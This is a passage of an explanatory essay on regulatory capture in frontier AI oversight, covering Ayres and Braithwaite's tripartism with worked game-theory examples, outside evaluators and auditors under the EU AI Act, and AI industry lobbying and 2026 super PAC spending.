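| Two | 4.2 | 12.7 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Three | 0.06 | 1.3 | 4.5% | 0.6% |

With three bodies, the advocates barely lobby, and the developers can stop them almost every time by spending $1.3 million. This low spending could be mistaken for a lack of interest in the rule on both sides. Even if the advocates organised all the residents and represented their full $120 million stake, their chance of winning would be 57 per cent with one body, 20 per cent with two and 2 per cent with three. They would need a stake of about $284 million, more than three times the developers', to have a 50 per cent chance with two bodies.

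The calculation exaggerates the effect if work at one stage helps at the next. Evidence that convinces a House committee can be reused in the Senate, and a serious accident may change minds at every stage at once. Advocates may also find a sponsor who can put the rule into a bill that has to pass, such as the annual defence budget, so that opponents cannot block the rule without blocking the whole bill.

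Once a rule is law, the need for several approvals makes it harder to repeal. When the advocates represented only a tenth of the residents, the developers' campaign to repeal the light rule succeeded 77 per cent of the time. It would succeed 52 per cent of the time if two bodies had to approve the repeal, and 27 per cent if three did. A weak group therefore gains a lot from winning once, perhaps just after a disaster, even if its support later fades. But firms do not always need a repeal. They can ask Congress to cut the inspection budget or ask the agency to enforce the rule less strictly, and the agency can stop inspecting without anyone else's approval.

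## Tripartism: giving public interest groups a formal role

An agency can undo a rule by stopping enforcement, and the people the rule protects may not find out for years. In *Tripartism* (1991), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving a public interest group a formal place beside the regulator and the firm, so that somebody outside the agency would notice and could act. They developed the argument further in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Braithwaite writes on his website that without a third party, regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power".

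### What the group could do

Under tripartism, a public interest group and all its members have access to all the information the regulator has. The group takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and it can sue or prosecute under the statute on the same terms as the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite meant tripartism mainly for enforcing rules that a legislature had already settled. They thought writing new rules would need a wider range of participants.

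Workplace safety is the simplest case. An elected worker representative walks round the factory with the inspector, sits in on the meeting afterwards and receives the report. If the inspector fails to shut down a dangerous machine, the representative can take the same legal steps the inspector could have taken. Most Australian states had recently moved in this direction. Victoria had 14,000 such representatives and only 200 government inspectors.

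Ayres and Braithwaite expected tripartism to fail where the weaker party had neither power nor information, so they wanted the state to pay for lawyers and technical advisers as well as grant legal rights.

The group does not have to be a charity or even especially public-spirited. They suggested that car rental firms might be good guardians of a law on car quality, and that flour millers might be the best people to challenge a cosy arrangement that kept wheat prices high.

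### Why cooperation invites capture

The argument builds on work by the political scientist John Scholz, who treated enforcement as a game between a regulator and a firm. In his example, a firm that cooperates with a flexible regulator removes 100 tons of sulphur from the air for $2 million a year. If both sides insist on the letter of the law, the firm removes 75 tons for $3 million.

Suppose the light testing rule is law, and its costs and benefits recur every year. Developers can test seriously, looking for dangers the rule's authors did not foresee, or do the minimum that produces the right documents. The agency can overlook technical breaches or demand every procedure. The table gives invented yearly results in millions of dollars.

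| | Agency is flexible | Agency goes by the book |
|---|---|---|
| Developers test in earnest | Developers −20, residents +60 | Developers −45, residents +65 |
| Developers test on paper | Developers −5, residents +10 | Developers −30, residents +40 |

If the two sides met only once, developers would save 15 by testing on paper, whatever the agency did. An agency that cared only about the residents would do better to go by the book, whatever the developers did. In this prisoner's dilemma, total welfare would be 10 instead of the 40 that the two sides could reach by cooperating.

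But a regulator and a firm usually meet again. The agency can start flexible, go by the book the year after developers cheat, and relax when they return to honest testing, a strategy known as tit for tat. Developers who switched to paper tests for good would save 15 in the first year and lose 10 in every later year, which isn't worthwhile if they value a dollar next year at 60 cents or more today, after allowing for the chance that their dealings with the agency will end.

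Cooperation should therefore be easier where the same people deal with each other for a long time. In *Of Manners Gentle*, Grabosky and Braithwaite (1986) studied 96 Australian regulatory agencies and found that agencies were less likely to prosecute if they regulated few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors to the same companies, and hired many inspectors from the industry. An agency for frontier AI would probably have most of these features.

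The same conditions also favour corruption. An official and a firm who meet every year can sound each other out slowly, and a bribe can buy lax enforcement again and again. Ayres and Braithwaite compared this with police work, where corruption is more common in gambling and prostitution squads than among burglary investigators.

Agencies often try to prevent corruption by rotating their staff or limiting their discretion. But inspectors can't build relationships with firms if they move every year, or reward good faith if they must follow a rulebook. Tripartism was supposed to prevent corruption without giving up long relationships or flexible enforcement.

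### Capture that helps and capture that harms

Ayres and Braithwaite modelled capture as a change in what the agency cares about. Let α be a number from 0 to 1. The agency then tries to maximise

α × developers' result + (1 − α) × residents' result

At 0 the agency cares only about the residents, and at 1 only about the developers. In the testing example, suppose the developers move first in a single year and the agency responds.

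| α | Agency's response to honest tests | Agency's response to paper tests | Developers choose | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | By the book | By the book | Paper tests | 10 |
| Between 1/6 and 6/11 | Flexible | By the book | Honest tests | 40 |
| Above 6/11 | Flexible | Flexible | Paper tests | 5 |

An agency that ignores the developers' costs will demand paperwork that costs them 25 and is worth 5 to the residents. If it gives those costs a little weight, it will stop demanding such paperwork, and the developers will then have a reason to test honestly. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture". When α is one half, the agency weighs everybody's dollars equally and so maximises total welfare.

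If sympathy rises further and α passes 6/11, the agency tolerates cheating. Total welfare then falls from 40 to 5 if the two sides had been cooperating, which Ayres and Braithwaite call "inefficient capture", and from 10 to 5 if they had been in a standoff. They call the second change "zero-sum capture" because in other examples the firm might gain more than everybody else lost.

This is a looser use of "capture" than Carpenter and Moss's. By their definition, an agency that took fair account of the developers' costs would not be captured, because it would not have moved away from the public interest.

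Developers in a standoff would gain 10 from fair treatment and 25 from an agency that tolerated cheating, so they have more reason to lobby for the second, harmful outcome. Ayres and Braithwaite hoped it would be easier to persuade an official to be reasonable than to ignore cheating. They wanted a professional culture in which colleagues would look down on officials who harassed honest firms or let cheats off.

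The model also implies that a bribe is good if it makes an official treat honest firms fairly. Ayres and Braithwaite rejected this conclusion because they cared about how officials reach decisions as well as whether the decisions turn out well.

### What a third party changes

Suppose the developers can push α above 6/11 by spending 6 a year on dinners, friendly attention and hints of future jobs. Paper tests save them 15, so they gain 9. Suppose also that a group with the agency's information can see that the tests are worthless and take the developers to court. If it wins, they face the by-the-book result and lose 30 instead of 5. Capture leaves the developers worse off on average once the chance that the group sues and wins is above 36 per cent, so the group can protect the residents even if it loses most of its cases.

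The developers could also try to win over the group. In Ayres and Braithwaite's model, a firm has to capture every group with the right to sue, because a single lawsuit is enough to undo the deal. If each group costs 6, like the agency, the developers would pay 12 to capture the agency and one group, which is still less than the 15 they save. With two groups they would pay 18, so they would do better to test honestly. Ayres and Braithwaite also thought that some activists could not be bought, and doubted that any company would be foolish enough to offer Ralph Nader a bribe.

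A right to sue is of little use to a group that can't afford a lawyer. Suppose a case costs 2 and succeeds half the time. Winning is worth 30 to the residents, so a group that represents a tenth of them would expect to gain only 1.5 and wouldn't sue. If the developers had to repay the group's costs whenever it won, its average cost would fall to 1 and it would sue. American law goes further for fraud against the government. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Ayres and Braithwaite reported a surge in such suits, mostly against defence contractors, after Congress revived the procedure.

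A seat at the negotiations also matters because agencies settle most disputes without going to court. Robert Kagan's study of the agency that ran the American freeze on wages and prices in 1971 found that businesses and unions were twice as likely to get an accommodating answer if they made their case in person instead of in writing. Those who came in person may have had better cases, but a group that is never present cannot gain any advantage from appearing in person.

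### Who chooses the guardian

In the simplest version of tripartism, the state picks one public interest group, or lets a council of these groups pick, and the group's members elect their negotiator. The chosen group could become complacent, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted its position to be contestable. They borrowed the idea from economists who argue that a company with no competitors may still keep its prices low if a rival could easily enter the market. Similarly, a group that was too lenient with a firm would risk losing its seat to another group, and its negotiator would risk losing the next election.

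They admitted that few markets work this way. Their example of contestability in politics came from the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, where one of them had worked. In the early 1980s the federation could fill seats on only about 50 product standards committees. It sometimes turned down a seat "for the time being" but asked for drafts and minutes, so that the committee knew it might join later. The political scientist Ross Cheit objected that what matters is who actually takes part. One insider's account of a single organisation is not much evidence against him.

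Other scholars have suggested ways to make the choice of groups more democratic. Joshua Cohen and Joel Rogers wanted political parties to include in their election platforms which groups they would recognise, and on what terms. Philippe Schmitter proposed giving every citizen a publicly funded voucher to assign to a group. If each of the 100 million residents in the testing example had a voucher worth 10 cents, the groups would share $10 million, and no resident would have to pay anything. Many would know nothing about AI testing, though, and might choose the group with the best advertisements.

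Seidenfeld, in *Empowering stakeholders; limits on collaboration as the basis for flexible regulation*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion about newcomers. He thought collaboration could work only if the mainstream of a rule's beneficiaries could keep out fringe groups with an ideological or organisational interest in wrecking the collaboration. But contestability depends on challengers who accuse the official guardian of selling out. A group that wants stricter tests and a group that wants to halt AI development could both claim to speak for the residents, and whoever decided which was the fringe would have a lot of power.

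### When the group wants more than the law requires

Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a public interest group's demands would mostly offset the firm's in a negotiation. They were replying to a common worry among businesses that such a group will demand too much. Suppose the law requires 100 hours of testing, the developers offer 60 and the agency asks for 100. If they split the difference, the developers do 80 hours. If a group joins and asks for 140, the average of the three positions is 100. The group would have to ask for more than 200 hours to move the result further from the legal requirement than it was without the group.

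This argument depends on the assumption that the law sets the right standard. If the legislature had adopted the strict testing rule, a group that pushed enforcement up to the legal standard could leave total welfare lower than slightly lax enforcement would.

An extreme group could do more damage in court, because one lawsuit against an honest firm can end cooperation. If a group sued developers who were testing in earnest, the residents would gain 5 that year. But if the developers responded by switching to paper tests, the residents would lose 20 every year afterwards.

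Ayres and Braithwaite argued that groups behave recklessly largely because regulators exclude them. A group that cannot tell whether the developers are cheating will always want the agency to go by the book, since doing so gains the residents 5 if the developers are honest and 30 if they are not. A group with full information can sue only the developers who cheat. Groups without influence may also settle for symbolic victories because they have nothing else to show their members. Rogers added that a weak group has little reason to protect a long-term relationship if it may not survive to benefit from it.

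The best evidence for this view came from large trade unions, such as the Australian Council of Trade Unions, which rarely gave up practical gains for a dramatic fight. But union members can see the results in their pay and working conditions, whereas supporters of an environmental or safety group usually can't check what its negotiators achieved. Ayres and Braithwaite conceded that such a group may lose donations if it becomes conciliatory.

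Having more than one guardian also makes lawsuits against honest developers more likely. Suppose each group independently has a one in ten chance of suing honest developers in any year. The chance that at least one sues is 19 per cent with two groups and 65 per cent with ten. Adding groups makes capture harder but also makes cooperation more likely to break down, so the best number is probably small.

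### Influence that costs nothing

*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a 1993 critique in *Critical Review*, argued that the proposal did not take seriously enough "the subtle and multifarious influences of interest groups". It concluded that giving powers to public interest groups was unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare.

The critique has some merit, because in the formal model a firm captures a group only by spending money on it. In practice, a group's staff may hope to work for the firm one day, or after years of meetings may come to see the problem as the firm does. A firm can also fund a group's other projects without asking for anything.

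Ayres and Braithwaite knew that capture could happen without payment. They suggested that many officials go easy on firms because they want a quiet working life. They noted that tripartism would change this, since going easy on a firm would now mean a fight with the public interest group. This is a good answer for officials who dislike conflict, but it does not help much if the group's own negotiator has come to agree with the firm, because her members would have to notice the change and will usually know less than she does.

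### What happened when groups had a role

Much of the early evidence suggests that weak groups are a bigger problem than extreme ones. Joseph Rees studied a programme on large construction sites in California, where joint committees of managers and workers took over routine safety inspections from the state's inspectors. The programme's designers estimated that enforcing the regulations could prevent only 40 to 60 per cent of the injuries that kept people off work. The committees could deal with the remaining hazards too, and usually agreed on a solution without consulting the rules. But when the two sides disagreed, managers would accept only what the regulations required, and some simply announced a decision.

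Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found that it was less effective where workers were more involved. But he measured involvement by complaints per worker, and workers may complain more where enforcement is already failing. A right to complain is also much weaker than the formal role tripartism would give them.

*Preventing Capture Through Consumer Empowerment Programs* (Schwarcz, 2014) distinguishes two ways to strengthen the consumers' side. In proxy advocacy, an independent government office argues for the public in regulatory proceedings. In tripartite programmes, the government helps private groups take part, for example by giving them places on an advisory panel or reimbursing their costs.

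Proxy advocates became common in American state regulation of utility rates during the 1970s and 1980s. They avoid Olson's problem because nobody has to volunteer. If a power company asks for $100 million more from two million households, each stands to lose $50 and none will hire an economist to challenge the company's accounts. A charge of 25 cents per household would pay for a $500,000 office budget. But politicians often choose the head of such an office. In Texas the governor appoints the official who represents consumers in insurance cases, and insurers can lobby the governor too.

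A private group is freer to criticise the government but has to find its own money. Asking millions of people for small sums costs more than it raises. Wisconsin solved this problem in 1979 by creating a Citizens Utility Board that could put leaflets in households' utility bills. California's utility commission tried something similar by giving a consumer group space in a power company's billing envelopes, but in 1986 the US Supreme Court ruled that this violated the company's freedom of speech.

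California also pays private groups that make a "substantial contribution" to a decision on utility rates. Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, set up a similar system for insurance, in which an insurer that asks for a rate increase has to pay the costs of a group that successfully challenges it. Like the example in which developers repay a group's costs when it wins, this helps groups with strong cases but leaves them to bear the risk of trying a new argument. The regulator also decides whether a group's contribution was substantial, so it can punish a group for criticising it by refusing to pay.

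It is hard to tell how much such programmes have changed prices, because a state is most likely to create a consumer advocate when voters are already angry about their bills, and its regulator might have become tougher anyway. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, list consumer empowerment programmes among the existing defences against capture, alongside measures such as appointing "devil's advocates" inside agencies. They say research on preventing capture is at an early stage.

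Seidenfeld examined three American attempts at collaboration. In negotiated regulation, interested parties help draft a rule. Citizen suits let private people seek penalties for violations. Under Project XL, the Environmental Protection Agency negotiated special terms with individual plants. All three had received overwhelming praise, but he concluded that none was truly collaborative, because some participants did not seek consensus or some seriously affected people had no representative. He thought collaboration could work on local issues, among groups willing to cooperate and accountable to the people they represented. A national rule about frontier AI would therefore not be a promising case.

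Wansley (2015), in *Virtuous Capture*, proposed relying on businesses that profit from good regulation. A government that cannot pass a carbon tax over oil companies' objections can subsidise clean energy firms, which may later grow strong enough to lobby for the tax. Wansley argued that the oil companies might fail to stop this because their managers may think only a few years ahead, they may be weaker in some states than in Washington, and it is easier to win a subsidy for one industry than a tax on another.

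Insurers could fill this role in AI regulation if they had to pay for accidents. Companies that sell testing services could too, and unlike the residents, they would have enough at stake to hire lobbyists. But a testing company gains from any rule that requires more tests, including the strict rule, even though that rule is worth 10 less to society than the light one.

### Outsiders in the oversight of frontier AI

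The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice sets out how they can comply. The Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to invite developers to take part in drawing up the code, while civil society groups and academics "may support the process". The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to write the code. More than 1,000 participants contributed, and it appeared in July 2025.

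Unlike other participants, developers had separate workshops with the drafters and could refuse to sign the finished code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission needed developers' signatures for the code to be useful, so a developer could gain influence by threatening not to sign. An advocacy group that walked out could embarrass the Commission but could not stop the code from working.

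Ayres and Braithwaite would probably have approved of inviting so many people to help write a rule. Their three rights are more relevant to enforcement, where the AI Act gives advocacy groups a much smaller role. Developers who sign the code give their safety reports to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about its developer, rather like the car rental firms in Ayres and Braithwaite's example. A scientific panel, whose members the Commission selects, can send the AI Office formal alerts. Advocacy groups have no equivalent powers over the developers of these models.

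Civil society groups have seats on the Act's advisory forum, whose members the Commission appoints from industry, universities and non-commercial groups. The forum can give opinions, but membership doesn't give groups the right to see developers' confidential reports or take a developer to court.

Some proposals would move further from tripartism. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that government-licensed private bodies certify developers who choose to join. In return, these developers would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The certifying body would be a kind of outsider, but the public would lose a way to challenge the developers in court.

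In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside frontier AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator could learn more than a group that reads the regulator's files, because the evaluator could examine a model before its release and talk to the people who built it. But these promises are voluntary, so unless a company agrees otherwise, it decides whom to admit and what they may publish, and it can end the arrangement.

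An evaluator who depends on a developer's goodwill is in much the same position as an auditor the developer hires. Suppose an auditing firm makes $1 million a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the contract for ten years. An honest report of danger could cost it $10 million. A developer that wants a reassuring report can hire a different auditor the next year, so it doesn't need a secret deal, which would be risky and expensive. Making audits compulsory by law would not remove this pressure if the developer still chose the auditor.

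Changing who chooses and pays auditors can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally hired their own auditors, but some were instead assigned random auditors, who were paid from a central fund and had their work checked. These auditors reported more accurately, and the plants they audited polluted less. An independent auditor is still not a tripartite guardian, because she reports what she finds and somebody else decides what to do about it.

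| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsider | Who pays | What the outsider sees | What the outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripartite group | The state or a council of groups | Members, donors and the state | Whatever the regulator sees | Negotiate and sue |
| Participant in the EU code | Groups apply to take part | Mostly the groups themselves | Drafts of the code | Comment |
| Evaluator embedded by a voluntary promise | The developer, unless it gives up the choice | Depends on the agreement | What the developer allows | Report as far as the agreement permits |
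| Auditor hired by the developer | The developer | The developer | What the contract allows | Give an opinion |
| Auditor assigned at random | A regulator or other neutral body | A central fund | What the law requires the developer to show | Report to the regulator |

Full tripartism would be difficult to apply to frontier AI because some of the evidence is dangerous to share. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted all the group's members to have the regulator's information, so they could tell whether their negotiator had sold them out. But if tests show that a model can help people break into power stations, the regulator cannot send the details to thousands of members. It could give a few representatives security clearance, but they could not then explain to their members why they had accepted a deal.

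The regulator could partly solve this problem by giving clearance to representatives from two rival groups. If one became too friendly with the developers, the other would have seen the same evidence and could object. In the testing example, two groups were enough to make capture unprofitable. But the regulator would still decide who received clearance, so it could keep out the groups most likely to criticise it.

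## Who pays for each side of the fight over AI regulation

A public interest group needs money to pay its staff, even if the law lets it see documents and sue. In American AI policy, people who own or run AI companies provide much of the money on both sides.

### Who wants what

Most of the proposed safety rules would apply to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. These companies also lobby on other issues. OpenAI and Anthropic told Congress that they had lobbied on copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement as well as cybersecurity, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

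Chip makers gain when any AI developer expands. Nvidia's main dispute with the government is over exports, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* mentions an estimate that American restrictions have cost it $50 billion in sales to China. Investors have stakes in many AI companies at once. The founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, back a political network that wants light regulation and preemption, meaning a federal law that would override state AI laws.

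Safety advocates include small nonprofits such as the Alliance for Secure AI Action and a much richer political network called Public First. The wider public is angry about several things, and someone worried about an electricity bill may have no opinion on how developers should test their models. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mostly because of the environment and their quality of life. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports a CNBC survey in which 52 per cent of registered voters wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules.

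The testing-rule example assumed three developers with identical interests, but real developers' interests differ a lot. Meta and OpenAI have opposed state regulation, arguing that a patchwork of laws would be hard to follow, while Anthropic has given $40 million to a group that wants tighter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also argued for strict limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would cost Nvidia money.

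OpenAI is divided internally. Its executives have called for federal safety rules, but its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI said the couple gave the money in a personal capacity. All the developers probably agree on some matters, though. OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection so that competitors can share information, which would help any company that wants to discuss security with its rivals.

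### Lobbying in Washington

Companies that lobby the federal government have to report their spending every quarter. The table gives four companies' own totals in millions of dollars.

| Company | July–September 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Nvidia | 1.9 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | Under 1 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

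Most of the 2025 figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and Meta's latest total comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Meta still spends slightly more than the other three together, but it lobbies about privacy, content moderation and digital taxes as well as AI, and nobody outside the company can say how much of the $5.9 million went to each issue.

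The reports also list the topics a company lobbied on, but not whether it supported or opposed a measure. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*, Anthropic's list included the AI provisions of a children's online safety bill, export controls and a bill that would make data centre developers pay for the electricity costs they cause.

Many other companies lobby on AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. Moore's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that the watchdog Public Citizen counted more than one in four federal lobbyists working on AI that year, overwhelmingly for corporate interests. Some of those corporations are customers of the developers and might want the developers to bear more of the legal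 responsibility for accidents.

On 21 October 2026 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, published *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, which put third-quarter lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million. The three companies' own reports add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the lobbying law's. That difference makes the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't explain why adding up the same reports would give a larger total.

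POGO may also have counted the reports of outside lobbying firms, which separately declare their clients' fees. A company with its own lobbyists already includes those fees in its total, so adding the two would count them twice. This is an inference, but the numbers fit it fairly well. POGO found that spending had risen 22 per cent since the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, against $4.4 million in the companies' own reports. The gap is about $1.7 million in both quarters, as expected if the companies pay outside firms a steady retainer.

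Infobae's total for Nvidia also appears too high. It puts the company's spending for the first nine months of 2026 at $6.04 million. Nvidia reported $3.4 million for the second and third quarters, which would leave $2.64 million for the first, but its own quarterly total did not pass $2 million until the third. By the companies' own figures, the three spent less than POGO thought, but their spending rose faster, by 31 per cent in one quarter.

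Safety groups spend far less on lobbying than AI companies do. According to Truthout, an analysis of lobbying on AI and national security by OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, found that groups concerned with AI risk and civil rights typically spend in the low six figures. Anthropic alone spent about $5.6 million in the first nine months of 2026. However, lobbying reports leave out most advertising and public campaigning, and the pro-regulation side has much more money for those than for lobbying.

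### Two networks in the 2026 midterms

In August 2025 a group of technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, or committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. They modeled it on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which in 2024 had opposed candidates hostile to the industry and supported friendly ones from both parties. Two former members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, started Public First a few months later to oppose Leading the Future.

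| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards and a larger role for states |
| Best-known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm ($50 million); Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Anthropic ($40 million, to the nonprofit only); Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Committee for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
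| Committee for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Both networks advertised for candidates from both parties, and their ads did not always mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". A donor who wants a particular AI policy does not need to persuade voters to support it if they will elect a candidate who favors it for other reasons.

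The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who wrote a state AI safety law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million to $8.3 million against him in the Democratic primary in June 2026, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35 per cent to 39 per cent.

The side with nearly twice the money lost, though one race is little evidence of how well money works in general. It is also unclear what Leading the Future gained by winning. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat went to another supporter of regulation. Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

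Leading the Future may have gained more from its effect on other legislators. A state legislator who is considering sponsoring a similar bill and hopes to run for Congress one day now knows that doing so might hurt her campaign. If she drops the idea, nobody will see it, and no count of wins and losses will include it.

### Why the win rates mean little

A Bloomberg article carried by NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed (85 per cent) won, although two races were still undecided. Public First backed 17 candidates, and 10 (59 per cent) won. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway.

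Leading the Future's win rate is compatible with its money having had no influence on the results. A group that backed 36 candidates who each had a 97 per cent chance of winning and 12 who each had an even chance would expect about 41 winners even if its money had no effect, though Leading the Future's actual mix of seats was probably different. Stan reports that, by Fortune's count, most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost.

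The national swing between the parties also distorts the win rates. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, with 260 seats in the House, so a network that backed more Democrats would have looked more effective that year. A winner also may not support the network's policies. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose. McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries, has called for federal "guardrails".

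Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Spending on safe seats is less risky for donors and could still be useful, since a member of Congress is likely to return a donor's call.

Extra spending may not help if voters dislike the spender, although in the models of Becker and Tullock it always improves the spender's chances. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, although the state normally elects Republicans. Andrews might have won without the nickname, since Democrats gained nine Senate seats that night.

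### Donors who withdrew

Leading the Future lost some of its support because of the campaign against Bores. Brockman, who had already given $25 million with his wife, dropped a plan to give another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the only Democrat among the super PAC's named funders, distanced himself in mid-October and said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

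Brockman's second gift would have been 18 per cent of the $140 million in commitments that Leading the Future had announced. A group that depends on a few donors can organise them easily, but when one leaves, nobody else may be able to fill the gap. Companies' allies have this weakness as much as advocates do. Employees had leverage over Brockman that voters did not, because OpenAI has to compete for its engineers.

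Some of the same donors also gave to other political groups. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $2.5 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, according to a post-election report described in UA.News' *Super PAC prezydenta Trumpa wydał 471 mln dolarów na wybory w USA*. MAGA Inc. spent $471 million on the midterms, several times as much as the two AI networks together. Donors who want the president's help with AI policy can give to a committee that never mentions AI, and counts of "AI money" will leave out those gifts.

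### Why the totals differ

News organisations published very different totals for AI money in the midterms. Much of the difference comes from what they chose to count.

| What the total covers | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Both networks, primaries only | 50.7 |
| Spending on federal candidates for and against stricter rules, to 20 October | 73.0 |
| All AI super PACs' spending on House and Senate seats | 79 |
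| Leading the Future ("at least" 54) plus Public First (over 63, by its own count) | Over 117 |
| Donations from AI companies, executives and investors | Over 180 |

The first total is Sledge's. The second comes from CNBC's figures, which give opponents of strict rules $26 million in the primaries and $8 million in the general election, and supporters $32.1 million and $6.9 million. CNBC's own total was $78.5 million, which is $5.5 million more than these parts. The missing money was probably not primary spending, because the primary figures add up to $58.1 million, which is already the 74 per cent of the total that CNBC attributed to the primaries. CNBC's total nearly matches the $79 million in the next row, which is the figure for 68 seats in the writer Molly White's tracker.

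CNBC's primary figure is still $7.4 million higher than Sledge's. CNBC may have included smaller groups that also want stronger safeguards, while Sledge counted only the two large networks.

The jump to $117 million may partly reflect costs that don't count as spending on a federal candidate. Both networks pay for staff, issue ads, and state races like the one for governor of Florida. Public First's nonprofit can't use Anthropic's $40 million on elections, so its own count may include some of that money. Bloomberg's number for Leading the Future may also include transfers between committees. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* reports that the main committee had received $75.98 million by 14 October and paid out $52.16 million, but $47 million of that went to other committees, which then bought the ads. Adding the transfers to the ad spending would count the same dollars twice.

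Totals that count gifts and pledges are larger still. Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). The rest may have gone to the network's other committees or its nonprofit, or may have been pledged but not yet paid. Campaign Legal Center's $180 million figure also includes gifts to both sides, so it doesn't measure how much anyone spent on weakening regulation.

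Most of these totals are provisional because they appeared before 3 December, when the committees filed their post-election reports covering spending up to 23 November. Even the final reports won't identify every donor, because nonprofits such as Build American AI can run issue ads without disclosing who funds them. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group alleges this broke federal disclosure rules.

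Supporters of stricter rules outspent their opponents by $39 million to $34 million on the narrowest comparison, which counts only money spent on federal candidates up to 20 October. That is unusual for safety advocates. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". This is roughly right for lobbying by nonprofits and companies but wrong for the elections, because an AI company backed the supporters of stricter rules.

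### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described this kind of alliance in 1983, using the example of bans on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because they had no legal competition that day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers could quietly reward those politicians, without the two groups needing to like each other or even meet.

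Yandle's theory helps explain why a rule often takes a particular form. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act led regulators to require equipment called scrubbers in new coal-fired power plants, even those that burned clean coal. Environmentalists wanted less pollution, and producers of dirty eastern coal wanted to keep their customers from switching to cleaner western coal. The scrubber requirement removed the reason to switch. A limit on total emissions would probably have cleaned the air more cheaply, but it would not have helped the eastern mines.

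A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this strategy "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. Oliver Williamson had already analysed an example from American coal mining, where large, heavily mechanised mines could afford an expensive wage agreement with the miners' union, but smaller mines, which relied more on labour, could not.

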